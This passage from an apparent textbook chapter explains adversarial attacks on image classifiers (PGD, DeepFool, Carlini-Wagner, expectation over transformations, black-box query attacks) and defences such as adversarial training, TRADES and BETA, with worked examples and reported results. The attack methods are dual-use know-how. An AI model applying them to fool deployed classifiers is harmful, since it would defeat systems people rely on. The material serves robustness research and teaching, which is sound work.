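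Textbook projected gradient descent steps along the gradient, so an input with a steeper slope moves further. Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adapting Step-size* that the sign version amounts to the textbook method with a separate step size for each input, chosen to cancel out the size of its slope. The usual convergence proofs do not cover these step sizes, even for objectives whose local optima are all global. Tao, Bao and colleagues instead set the step sizes from all the gradients computed so far, and this method consistently outperformed the basic sign method in their experiments. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) develops the same idea.

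### DeepFool

PGD needs a budget. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation instead can use the exact formula for the distance to a linear boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula to neural networks by repeating it. For two classes separated by the boundary f(x) = 0, each step replaces f with its linear approximation at the current point and moves straight to the boundary of that approximation:

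$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

*DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks* points out that its attack is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, let f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so that the boundary is a circle of radius 1, and start at (2, 0). There f is 3 and its gradient is (4, 0), so the first step moves 3/4 = 0.75 towards the circle, to (1.25, 0). The next two steps reach (1.025, 0) and (1.0003, 0). In this example the search approaches the boundary without crossing it, so the label never changes. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, which here moves the point across the boundary to about (0.98, 0).

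With more than two classes, the algorithm does this calculation for each wrong class. It estimates the distance to each class by dividing the gap in scores by the length of that gap's gradient, then steps towards the nearest. For other norms, it divides by the dual norm of the gradient instead.

On a small network for CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average perturbation was 3.0% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The method of Szegedy's group needed 3.9% and took more than 7 seconds per image, compared with 0.22 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method needed 13%, but that comparison favours DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method is designed for ℓ∞ and changes every pixel by the full budget, and the experiment used the same budget for every image. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, because at each step it moves towards the boundary that appears nearest.

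### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also looked for the smallest perturbation, but for a target class t of the attacker's choice. The constraint that the model must output t is awkward for gradient descent, since a label either changes or doesn't. They replaced it with a function that is zero exactly when t has the highest logit or ties for it:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\right)$$

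Here Zᵢ is the logit of class i. While the attack is failing, f measures how far t is behind the leading class. They then used a penalty method, which moves a constraint into the objective and gives it a weight c:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The weight c determines whether the attack succeeds. For the linear model of the previous section, whose score was 1 and whose nearest boundary was 0.436 away in ℓ2, the penalty equals the score until the score reaches zero. With c = 0.2, the best δ has length 0.229 and leaves the score at 0.475, because a longer δ would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the weighted penalty. When c is at least about 0.381, the best δ has length 0.436, and the penalised problem has the same solution as the original.

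Any larger weight would also work in theory, but in practice a large weight makes gradient descent move towards the target class in whichever direction is fastest, and the distance term has little influence. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with the weight c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest weight that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search. Each round took up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts its own step sizes.

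The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps pixel values within their limits by a change of variables. It writes each pixel of the perturbed image as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every real number w, and then optimises w without constraint.

The choice of penalty mattered much more than the treatment of pixel limits. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes. The logit penalty succeeded on every image with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 3.47. The same formula with probabilities in place of logits succeeded on only 44%. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but with a larger average perturbation of 4.35.

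Carlini and Wagner found that a penalty based on softmax probabilities is hard to weight against the size of the perturbation. When a model is confident, a small change in the image hardly affects its probabilities, so the penalty has almost no slope at the start of the search. They measured an average slope of about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. A weight large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large by the end. A penalty based on logits changes at a much steadier rate, so one weight can work throughout.

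The result undermined defensive distillation, a leading defence at the time, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

### Averages over transformations

The attacks so far optimise one fixed image, and the perturbation often stops working after a slight rotation or a change of light. To find the more durable adversarial examples mentioned in the previous section, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, changed the objective. Let τ be a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness, and let k be the target class. Their method, expectation over transformations, solves

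$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\log P(k \mid \tau(x')) - \lambda\, d(\tau(x'), \tau(x))\right]$$

The second term turns the limit on the average distance between the transformed images into a penalty with weight λ. The distance d is measured in a colour space where colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

The solver cannot compute the average over all possible transformations, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. It therefore draws a few random transformations at each step and averages their gradients, as ordinary training does with small batches of examples. For a solid object, the solver optimises the colouring of its surface, and τ renders the object from a random viewpoint. Each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

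"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested perturbations optimised to work under random transformations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class. On average, Inception v3 assigned the target class to 96.4% of the transformed copies. The paper also tested a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial shell, photographed 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong class in 16 and a turtle in 2. The attack was less successful on a printed baseball, with 59 photographs labelled as the target, espresso, and 10 labelled correctly. Wider ranges of transformation generally needed larger perturbations.

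### Attacking several models at once

An attack can do well on average and still always fail under one condition. Suppose an attacker wants one perturbation to fool two models, where a negative margin means a model is fooled. Perturbation A gives margins of −5 on the first model and +1 on the second, while perturbation B gives −1 on both. A has the lower average, −2 against −1, but only B fools both models.

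Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, avoid this by minimising the attacker's loss on whichever model is hardest to fool. Let Fᵢ(δ) be that loss for model i, so that a low value means a successful attack, and let w be a list of K weights, one for each model, which are never negative and add up to 1. The problem is

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|w - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\right\|_2^2$$

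If γ is zero, the maximisation puts all the weight on the model with the highest loss. The last term makes the weights more equal, which makes the search more stable. A very large γ gives the plain average.

The solver alternates between one PGD step on δ with the weights fixed and one step on the weights with δ fixed. At perturbation A with equal weights, a weight step of size 0.1 changes the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.6), and projection back to a sum of 1 gives (0.2, 0.8). A then scores 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 and B scores −1, so the attacker now prefers B.

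Wang and colleagues attacked four MNIST classifiers whose parameters they knew, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2:

| | Equal weights | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A under attack | 1.05% | 2.47% |
| Accuracy of model B under attack | 0.07% | 0.37% |
| Accuracy of model C under attack | 41.10% | 7.39% |
| Accuracy of model D under attack | 35.03% | 5.81% |
| Attacks that fooled all four | 48.17% | 90.16% |

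The min-max attack was slightly less successful on the two easy models, but its gains on the two hard ones were much larger. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05, the share of attacks that fooled all four models rose from 73.29% to 84.36%. The method took 1.31 times as long as averaging. Adjusting the weights during the search was important. When Wang and colleagues started a new MNIST attack with the final weights and kept them fixed, it fooled all four models only 77.84% of the time.

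The same formula covers other problems if the Fᵢ stand for images or transformations instead of models. With transformations and equal weights, it becomes expectation over transformations. When Wang and colleagues required CIFAR-10 attacks to work both on the unaltered image and under five alterations, such as flipping and cropping, min-max raised the success rate on one model from 61.13% to 67.49%. They also looked for a single perturbation that would cause every image in a group of ten to be misclassified. On one network, min-max raised the share of groups in which all ten were misclassified from 4.5% to 11.8%, but lowered the share of individual images misclassified from 71.22% to 65.64%. In that case, the average is the better choice for an attacker who only wants as many errors as possible.

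### Black-box attacks

All the methods above need gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, so the solver has to estimate the gradient or work without it. The objective and the constraint stay the same.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) keeps PGD and estimates the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws a random direction ξ and queries the model at two points, a short distance σ forwards and backwards along it. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2σ, is roughly the slope in that direction. Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging over N directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

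$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L(x+\sigma\xi_i)-L(x-\sigma\xi_i)\right]\xi_i$$

L is the loss. If the entries of ξ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, errors from different directions tend to cancel, and the average approaches the true gradient as N grows. Measuring the slope separately for each input value would take more than 3,000 queries per step on a CIFAR-10 image, whereas NES can make useful progress with a few dozen.

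The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), works on systems that reveal only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original image in small random steps, keeping a step only if the model still misclassifies the result.

A recent alternative, described in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026), moves a swarm of candidate perturbations towards their weighted average, called the consensus point. The objective is minimised, and a candidate with objective value f has weight exp(−αf), so better candidates count for more. Each candidate also receives a random push, which is larger the further it is from the consensus point. A larger α brings the consensus point closer to the best candidate. For example,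 three candidates at 0, 1 and 2 with objective values 2, 1 and 3 have their consensus point at 0.85 if α = 1 and at 0.99 if α = 5.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the consensus method and NES both succeeded on every image, but the consensus method needed an average of 494 queries, compared with 1,822 for NES. It also used far fewer queries in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, which are much harder, it performed worst of all the methods tested.

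Roith and colleagues also proved that NES is closely related to consensus hopping, a simplified version of their method in which all the candidates move to the consensus point and scatter again at each step. With unlimited samples, a smooth objective and suitable settings, both methods approximate ordinary gradient steps. The two methods gave almost identical results in the experiments. The proof guarantees that they approach a point where the gradient is zero, which may be only a local optimum.

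### How close the solvers come to the best attack

Mądry and colleagues studied how much the starting point matters. For each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball. The loss dipped between end points, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The runs had therefore found many separate local maxima of similar height. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports many local optima, after a simple random search with different seeds produced different successful perturbations.

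From this and other tests, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes PGD as a reliable approximation to the worst case for such attacks.

The experiment is good evidence that, for these images, one run of PGD does about as well as many. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, it cannot show that the highest loss found is the highest in the ball. If one start in a million led to a much higher maximum, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, at least 3 starts in 100,000 would need to lead to it. The experiment also measured cross-entropy, which is only a surrogate for errors.

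A better test is to compare attacks with a known optimum, which is possible for very small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verification program, Reluplex, to find the smallest perturbation, to within 0.001, for an MNIST network with 72 hidden neurons. They tried 90 combinations of image and target class. For an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished on 81 of them under the ℓ∞ norm. The average perturbation was 0.211 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.193 for the optimum.

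They took this as support for the conjecture about PGD, and on average the attack did come close to the optimum. But in many individual cases the optimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best perturbation the attack had found. Taking random steps before the descent helped little, whereas a small step towards the known optimum was enough for gradient descent to go the rest of the way.

Running several attacks and keeping the best result brings the distance found closer to the true minimum. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a pool of attacks with an exact solver and found that the pool's distances were on average 4.09% too large on MNIST and 2.21% too large on CIFAR-10. The two sets of distances were also strongly correlated, so the attacks' results could be corrected to estimate the true distance. Exact solvers cannot handle large networks, and nobody knows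 whether the error stays this small on those networks.

On larger networks, one can still look for a better solver. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes a black-box attack that changes one pixel at a time, sets its colour values to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change only if it improves the attacker's objective. It reached better objective values than PGD without using gradients of the model under attack. It can also get stuck, as in the two-input example, where changing either input alone at (−1, 1) raises the margin from 1 to 3 or 9, and only changing both at once reaches the adversarial example at (1, −1).

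## Defence as a min-max problem

The attacks in the previous section take the model as given and search for δ. A defender chooses the model, and the attacker then looks for the perturbation that hurts that particular model most. Mądry and colleagues wrote both choices as one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

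Here 𝔼 is the average over the data distribution; training uses the average over the N training examples instead. The only change from ordinary training is the maximisation over δ, which is the attacker's inner problem. The minimisation over θ is the outer problem. Mądry and colleagues call the combination a saddle-point problem, after the point on a saddle that is lowest in one direction and highest in another. They trace such formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them in 1939 and 1945.

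A low average worst-case loss ρ guarantees robustness against every attack that stays within Δ, including attacks nobody has invented yet. When a classifier errs, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If ρ is 0.07, the classifier can err within Δ on at most 0.07/0.69, or about 10%, of inputs.

This guarantee requires the true maximum, but an attack finds only a lower bound on it. The lowest ρ that a network can reach may also be too high to be useful. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to predict the same class for every input, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. Larger networks reached lower values of ρ.

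### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training works on both problems in turn. Each step has four parts:

1. Batch: draw a few training examples.
2. Attack: for each example, run PGD against the model as it currently stands, to find a δ with a high loss.
3. Gradient: replace each x with x + δ, keep its original label y, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed.
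4. Update: move θ a short distance against the average gradient.

The perturbations are then out of date, because the model has changed, so the next step computes new ones.

The linear model used earlier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gives the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 1.0, where a positive score means the correct class. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation, (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), changes the input to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). This lowers the score to 0.65 and gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−0.65)) = 0.420. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is −0.343 times the attacked input. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (2.137, −0.897, 0.603). The lowest score an attacker can now force is 0.767, so the worst-case loss falls from 0.420 to 0.382.

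For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per example and a budget of 8/255. That takes eight gradient computations where ordinary training takes one. They compared three ways of training the same large network:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Under the fast gradient sign method | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the fast gradient sign method | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
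| Against 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the middle row, the defender solved the inner problem badly, using a one-step attack. This attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network learned to recognise them and did better on images attacked this way than on clean ones, but it had no robustness to PGD. More generally, if the attack falls well short of the maximum, the resulting update to θ can be misleading (*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, 2023).

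### The linear case

For a linear model with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution, and it turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the margin of an example be y(w·x + b), where b is a constant term. By the dual-norm identity, the most that an attacker with budget ε can take off the margin is ε‖w‖q, and the same perturbation maximises the loss:

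$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\log\left(1+e^{-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)}\right) = \log\left(1+e^{-\left(y(w\cdot x+b)\,-\,\varepsilon\|w\|_q\right)}\right)$$

Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore ordinary training with ε times the dual norm of the weights subtracted from every margin. In the example, the dual norm is 3.5 and ε is 0.1, so the margin drops from 1.0 to 0.65.

A common way to keep weights small is to add a multiple of their norm to the loss, a penalty that is equally strong however well the model classifies the data. Here the norm is inside the loss function, so it has little effect on examples that the model classifies correctly by a large margin. At a worst-case margin of 0.65, a small increase in ε‖w‖q raises the loss by 0.343 times that increase. At a worst-case margin of 6, the factor is only 0.0025.

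The formula also shows that scaling up a model's weights isn't enough to make it robust. Doubling w and b doubles the margin, but it also doubles the attacker's effect. Robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to ‖w‖q, which is the distance to the boundary. The attacker's norm determines which weights matter. An ℓ∞ attacker reduces the margin in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values, while an ℓ1 attacker reduces it in proportion to the largest absolute value.

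With more than two classes, each class j has its own weights wⱼ, and the attacker can reduce the correct class's lead over class j by up to ε‖w_y − wⱼ‖q. The perturbation that most reduces the lead over one class may do little to reduce the lead over another.

### Danskin's theorem and its misuse

Part 3 of the training step holds δ fixed, even though the worst δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this shortcut produces the right gradient. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one example and φ(θ) its maximum over Δ. Suppose that Δ is closed and bounded, as a ball is, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. When θ moves in a direction h, φ then changes at the rate

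$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where Δ*(θ) is the set of all the worst perturbations. If there is exactly one, δ*, then φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of g with δ held at δ*.

For example, let g = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −5 and 5. At θ = 3 the worst perturbation is δ = 3. Near θ = 3, the maximum of g over δ is φ(θ) = θ²/2, whose slope at 3 is 3. Holding δ at 3 and differentiating g with respect to θ also gives 3. The worst δ changes with θ, but g is flat in δ at its maximum, so a small change in δ has almost no effect on g.

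Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because many of their units have kinks where the gradient jumps. PGD may also return something other than the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and expected neither to matter much in practice. But they also wrongly concluded from the theorem that if the gradient at any worst perturbation is not zero, then moving θ against it lowers φ.

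*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a move can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Cevher, a co-author of the paper, gives a short counterexample in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (2023). Let the loss be g = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a worst perturbation, because the loss is always zero. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, so training lowers θ, for instance to −0.1. The attacker switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

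The original proof takes h to be the gradient at one worst perturbation and shows that φ rises in the direction h. The mistake is to infer from this that φ falls in the direction −h. That inference holds for a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |θ| does from 0.

No direction is downhill from θ = 0 in that example, because it is already the minimum. The same failure can occur where improvement is possible. Suppose a model has two parameters and the attacker has two perturbations, A and B, which give losses of

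$$g_A = 1 + 3\theta_1 + \theta_2, \qquad g_B = 1 - \theta_1 + \theta_2$$

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1. The gradient of A's loss is (3, 1), and a step of 0.1 against it gives (−0.3, −0.1), where A's loss is 0 but B's is 1.2. A step of 0.1 against the gradient of B's loss raises A's loss to 1.2. Lowering θ₂ alone by 0.1 reduces both losses to 0.9.

Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method by Latorre and colleagues, finds directions of this last kind. It computes several adversarial examples for the same input and combines their gradients, using weights that add up to 1. In the example, weights of 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B give the combined gradient (0, 1), which correctly points to θ₂. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts the method to language models.

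Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties cause the same problem unless the step is tiny. If A's loss started at 1.001 and B's at 1, A would be the only worst perturbation and Danskin's theorem would apply, but a step against A's gradient would lower the worst-case loss only if the learning rate were below 0.0005. Near ties are probably common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with similar losses in 100,000 restarts.

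Yet adversarial training works. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training examples fall steadily, and Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early in training on CIFAR-10, for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a standard method of rescaling a network's internal values). PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalisation and the usual kinked units, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

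The two-parameter example suggests one reason. If the defender keeps taking steps of 0.1 against the gradient of whichever perturbation is currently worst, starting with A, the losses develop as follows:

| Steps taken | Last step used | θ | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | A | (−0.3, −0.1) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | B | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
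| 3 | B | (−0.1, −0.3) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | (0, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first step raises the worst-case loss, but after four steps it has fallen to 0.6. The defender has used A once and B three times, the same proportions as the weights that DDi would choose. For convex problems, it is well understood how a method can make progress without reducing the loss at every step. A neural network's loss isn't convex in θ, so the example is only suggestive. Short steps help here. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that, even with a linear classifier, training may never settle if each side in turn moves all the way to its best response.

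The case for adversarial training rests on experiments, because Danskin's theorem supports less than people often cite it for. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for instance, gives the gradient formula without the condition that the worst perturbation be unique, though it notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact attack.

### Splitting robust error in two

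The saddle-point objective has no setting for how much a defender cares about inputs that nobody has attacked. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

The robust error on the left is one minus the robust accuracy. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack, and the boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Every input with an error somewhere in its ball counts towards exactly one of these shares, so they add up to the robust error. The five test images used earlier have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. With a budget of 8/255, one image counts towards the natural error and two count towards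 the boundary error, so the robust error of 60% is 20% natural error plus 40% boundary error.

Reducing either natural error or boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the best possible. As in the earlier threshold example, the result depends on the corrupted-instance definition of risk, and the trade-off disappears under the error-region definition.

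Both parts count errors, so training needs a surrogate for each. For two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign gives the prediction and a surrogate loss φ such as log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ), the method of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, solves

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second does not use the true label y. Its product f(x)f(x′) is negative when the model gives the original and perturbed inputs different labels, so the attacker looks for such an x′. A smaller λ gives this term more influence. In the stripes example, the solution approaches the constant classifier as λ goes to zero and the classifier that follows the stripes as λ grows.

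Zhang and colleagues proved that an expression built from these two terms is an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also constructed distributions on which the bound is tight to within an arbitrarily small amount, so no bound that holds for all distributions could be much better. The bound applies a further function to the first term, but the TRADES training objective drops that function and relies on tuning λ to make up for it.

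With more than two classes, the second term compares two lists of probabilities. The version set out in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\mathrm{loss}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i),\,p_\theta(x_i')\big)\right]$$

where p_θ(x) is the model's softmax output, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a larger β favours robustness. *THAT* (2021) argues that this works poorly with many classes, because classes with probabilities close to zero, which hardly matter to a user, make up most of the divergence.

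Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of about 57% for TRADES, in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most 47%. The method also won a 2018 competition with some 2,000 submissions.

### An attacker with the wrong objective

In Mądry and colleagues' objective, the attacker and the defender optimise the same surrogate loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake. Cross-entropy, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the error count, so a defender who lowers it also limits the errors, but an attacker can raise it without causing any.

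The earlier example with three classes showed that this can happen, and the effect grows with the number of classes. Robey and colleagues give an example that, with ten classes, comes to the following. The first class is correct, and the attacker can reach two points:

| Point | Model's probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.11, 0.09, 0.1, …, 0.1) | Correct | 2.21 |
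| B | (0.49, 0.51, 0, …, 0) | Wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, which is harmless, and misses the error at B. The loss at A is high because the model spreads its probability over all ten classes, although it gives no wrong class a higher probability than the correct one.

With K classes, a prediction can be correct with a cross-entropy loss of almost ln K (2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand) and wrong with a loss barely above ln 2. Between these two values, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is correct. Above ln K, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher one. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy exactly can therefore miss an adversarial example only if the highest loss within the budget is no more than ln K.

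Points A and B are only lists of probabilities, but Robey and colleagues also give a linear model in which an attacker faces the same choice. It has two inputs and three classes, with scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At x = (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It lowers the first score to 0.2 and leaves the others at zero, so the prediction is still correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the model wrongly predicts the third class, yet the cross-entropy is 0.92, lower than the 0.97 for (0, 0.8).

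The linear formula from earlier predicts this error. The weights of the first and third classes differ by (−1, −1), which has length √2, so the attacker can reduce the first class's lead over the third from 1 to 1 − 0.8√2 ≈ −0.13. Maximising cross-entropy misses the error because the loss grows with the scores of both wrong classes, while an error requires only one of those scores to exceed the first class's.

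### Giving each side its own objective

To repair this, Robey and colleagues return to the error count. Let err be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The min-max problem for err can go on two lines, with the attacker's problem as a constraint on the defender's:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{err}(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathrm{err}(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

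This is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another one inside its constraints. It has the same solutions as before, but each line can now have its own replacement for err.

The attacker's replacement for err uses the class scores. The difference fⱼ − f_y is positive when class j scores higher than the correct class y. Robey and colleagues call this difference the negative margin, and its largest value over the wrong classes is the margin with its sign reversed. As explained earlier, optimising the margin finds an error whenever one exists within the budget. The attacker can therefore maximise the negative margin instead of err without missing any errors, and can use gradients to do it. In the ten-class example, the largest negative margin is ln(0.10/0.11) ≈ −0.10 at A and ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04 at B, so the attacker chooses B.

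The defender still needs an upper bound on the error to push down, and cross-entropy provides one. Together, the two replacements give

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{loss}(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \max_{j\ne y}\left[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\right]$$

In Mądry and colleagues' version, defence is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. "Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game", by Robey and colleagues, proposes a version in which the two sides optimise different quantities.

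The BETA (best targeted attack) algorithm runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest negative margin. The defender then takes an ordinary training step on the cross-entropy at that point. BETA needs nine attacks per example instead of one when there are ten classes, and would need 999 when there are a thousand.

Robey and colleagues are right that an attack can maximise cross-entropy perfectly and still miss an error. But they go too far in saying that using a surrogate for both attack and defence voids all guarantees of robustness. Every error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so a low value of Mądry and colleagues' training objective guarantees robustness even if the perturbation with the highest loss is not an adversarial example. The bilevel objective gives a tighter bound. If A and B were the only points within reach, the min-max objective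 would be 2.21 and the bilevel objective 0.71, while the lowest loss consistent with an error is 0.69. The difference matters in practice because networks for CIFAR-10 make so many errors under attack that a loose bound gives little information about them.

The new formulation also violates an assumption of Danskin's theorem, that the attacker maximises the same function that the defender minimises. In the bilevel problem, changing θ also changes δ*, which can have a first-order effect on the cross-entropy that the usual gradient omits. BETA's training step still holds δ* fixed, so the theorem does not justify it even when the worst perturbation is unique.

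### Results on CIFAR-10 and robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues first tested BETA as an attack, on nine of the most robust models listed on RobustBench. Its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and BETA took about a fifth of the time. With the same number of steps, an existing targeted attack matched or very slightly beat BETA on all nine models. The result therefore supports attacking one class at a time, which others had already done, more than it supports BETA itself.

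The penalty for using cross-entropy is modest. For a network trained with PGD, Robey and colleagues measured accuracy of 45.91% under 40-step PGD with cross-entropy and 43.64% under 10-step BETA. On a later version of the same network, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 40.21% for BETA. Mądry and colleagues had also tried a margin-based loss on their CIFAR-10 network, which left accuracy at 46.8%, one point higher than cross-entropy did.

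BETA's main advantage in training is that it reduces robust overfitting. In ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, with several methods. They tested the version of each network that did best on held-out data and the version from the end of training, using five attacks with a budget of 8/255. Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the table shows the lowest figure from the five. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently.

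| Training method | Clean accuracy, best version | Robust accuracy, best version | Robust accuracy, last version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
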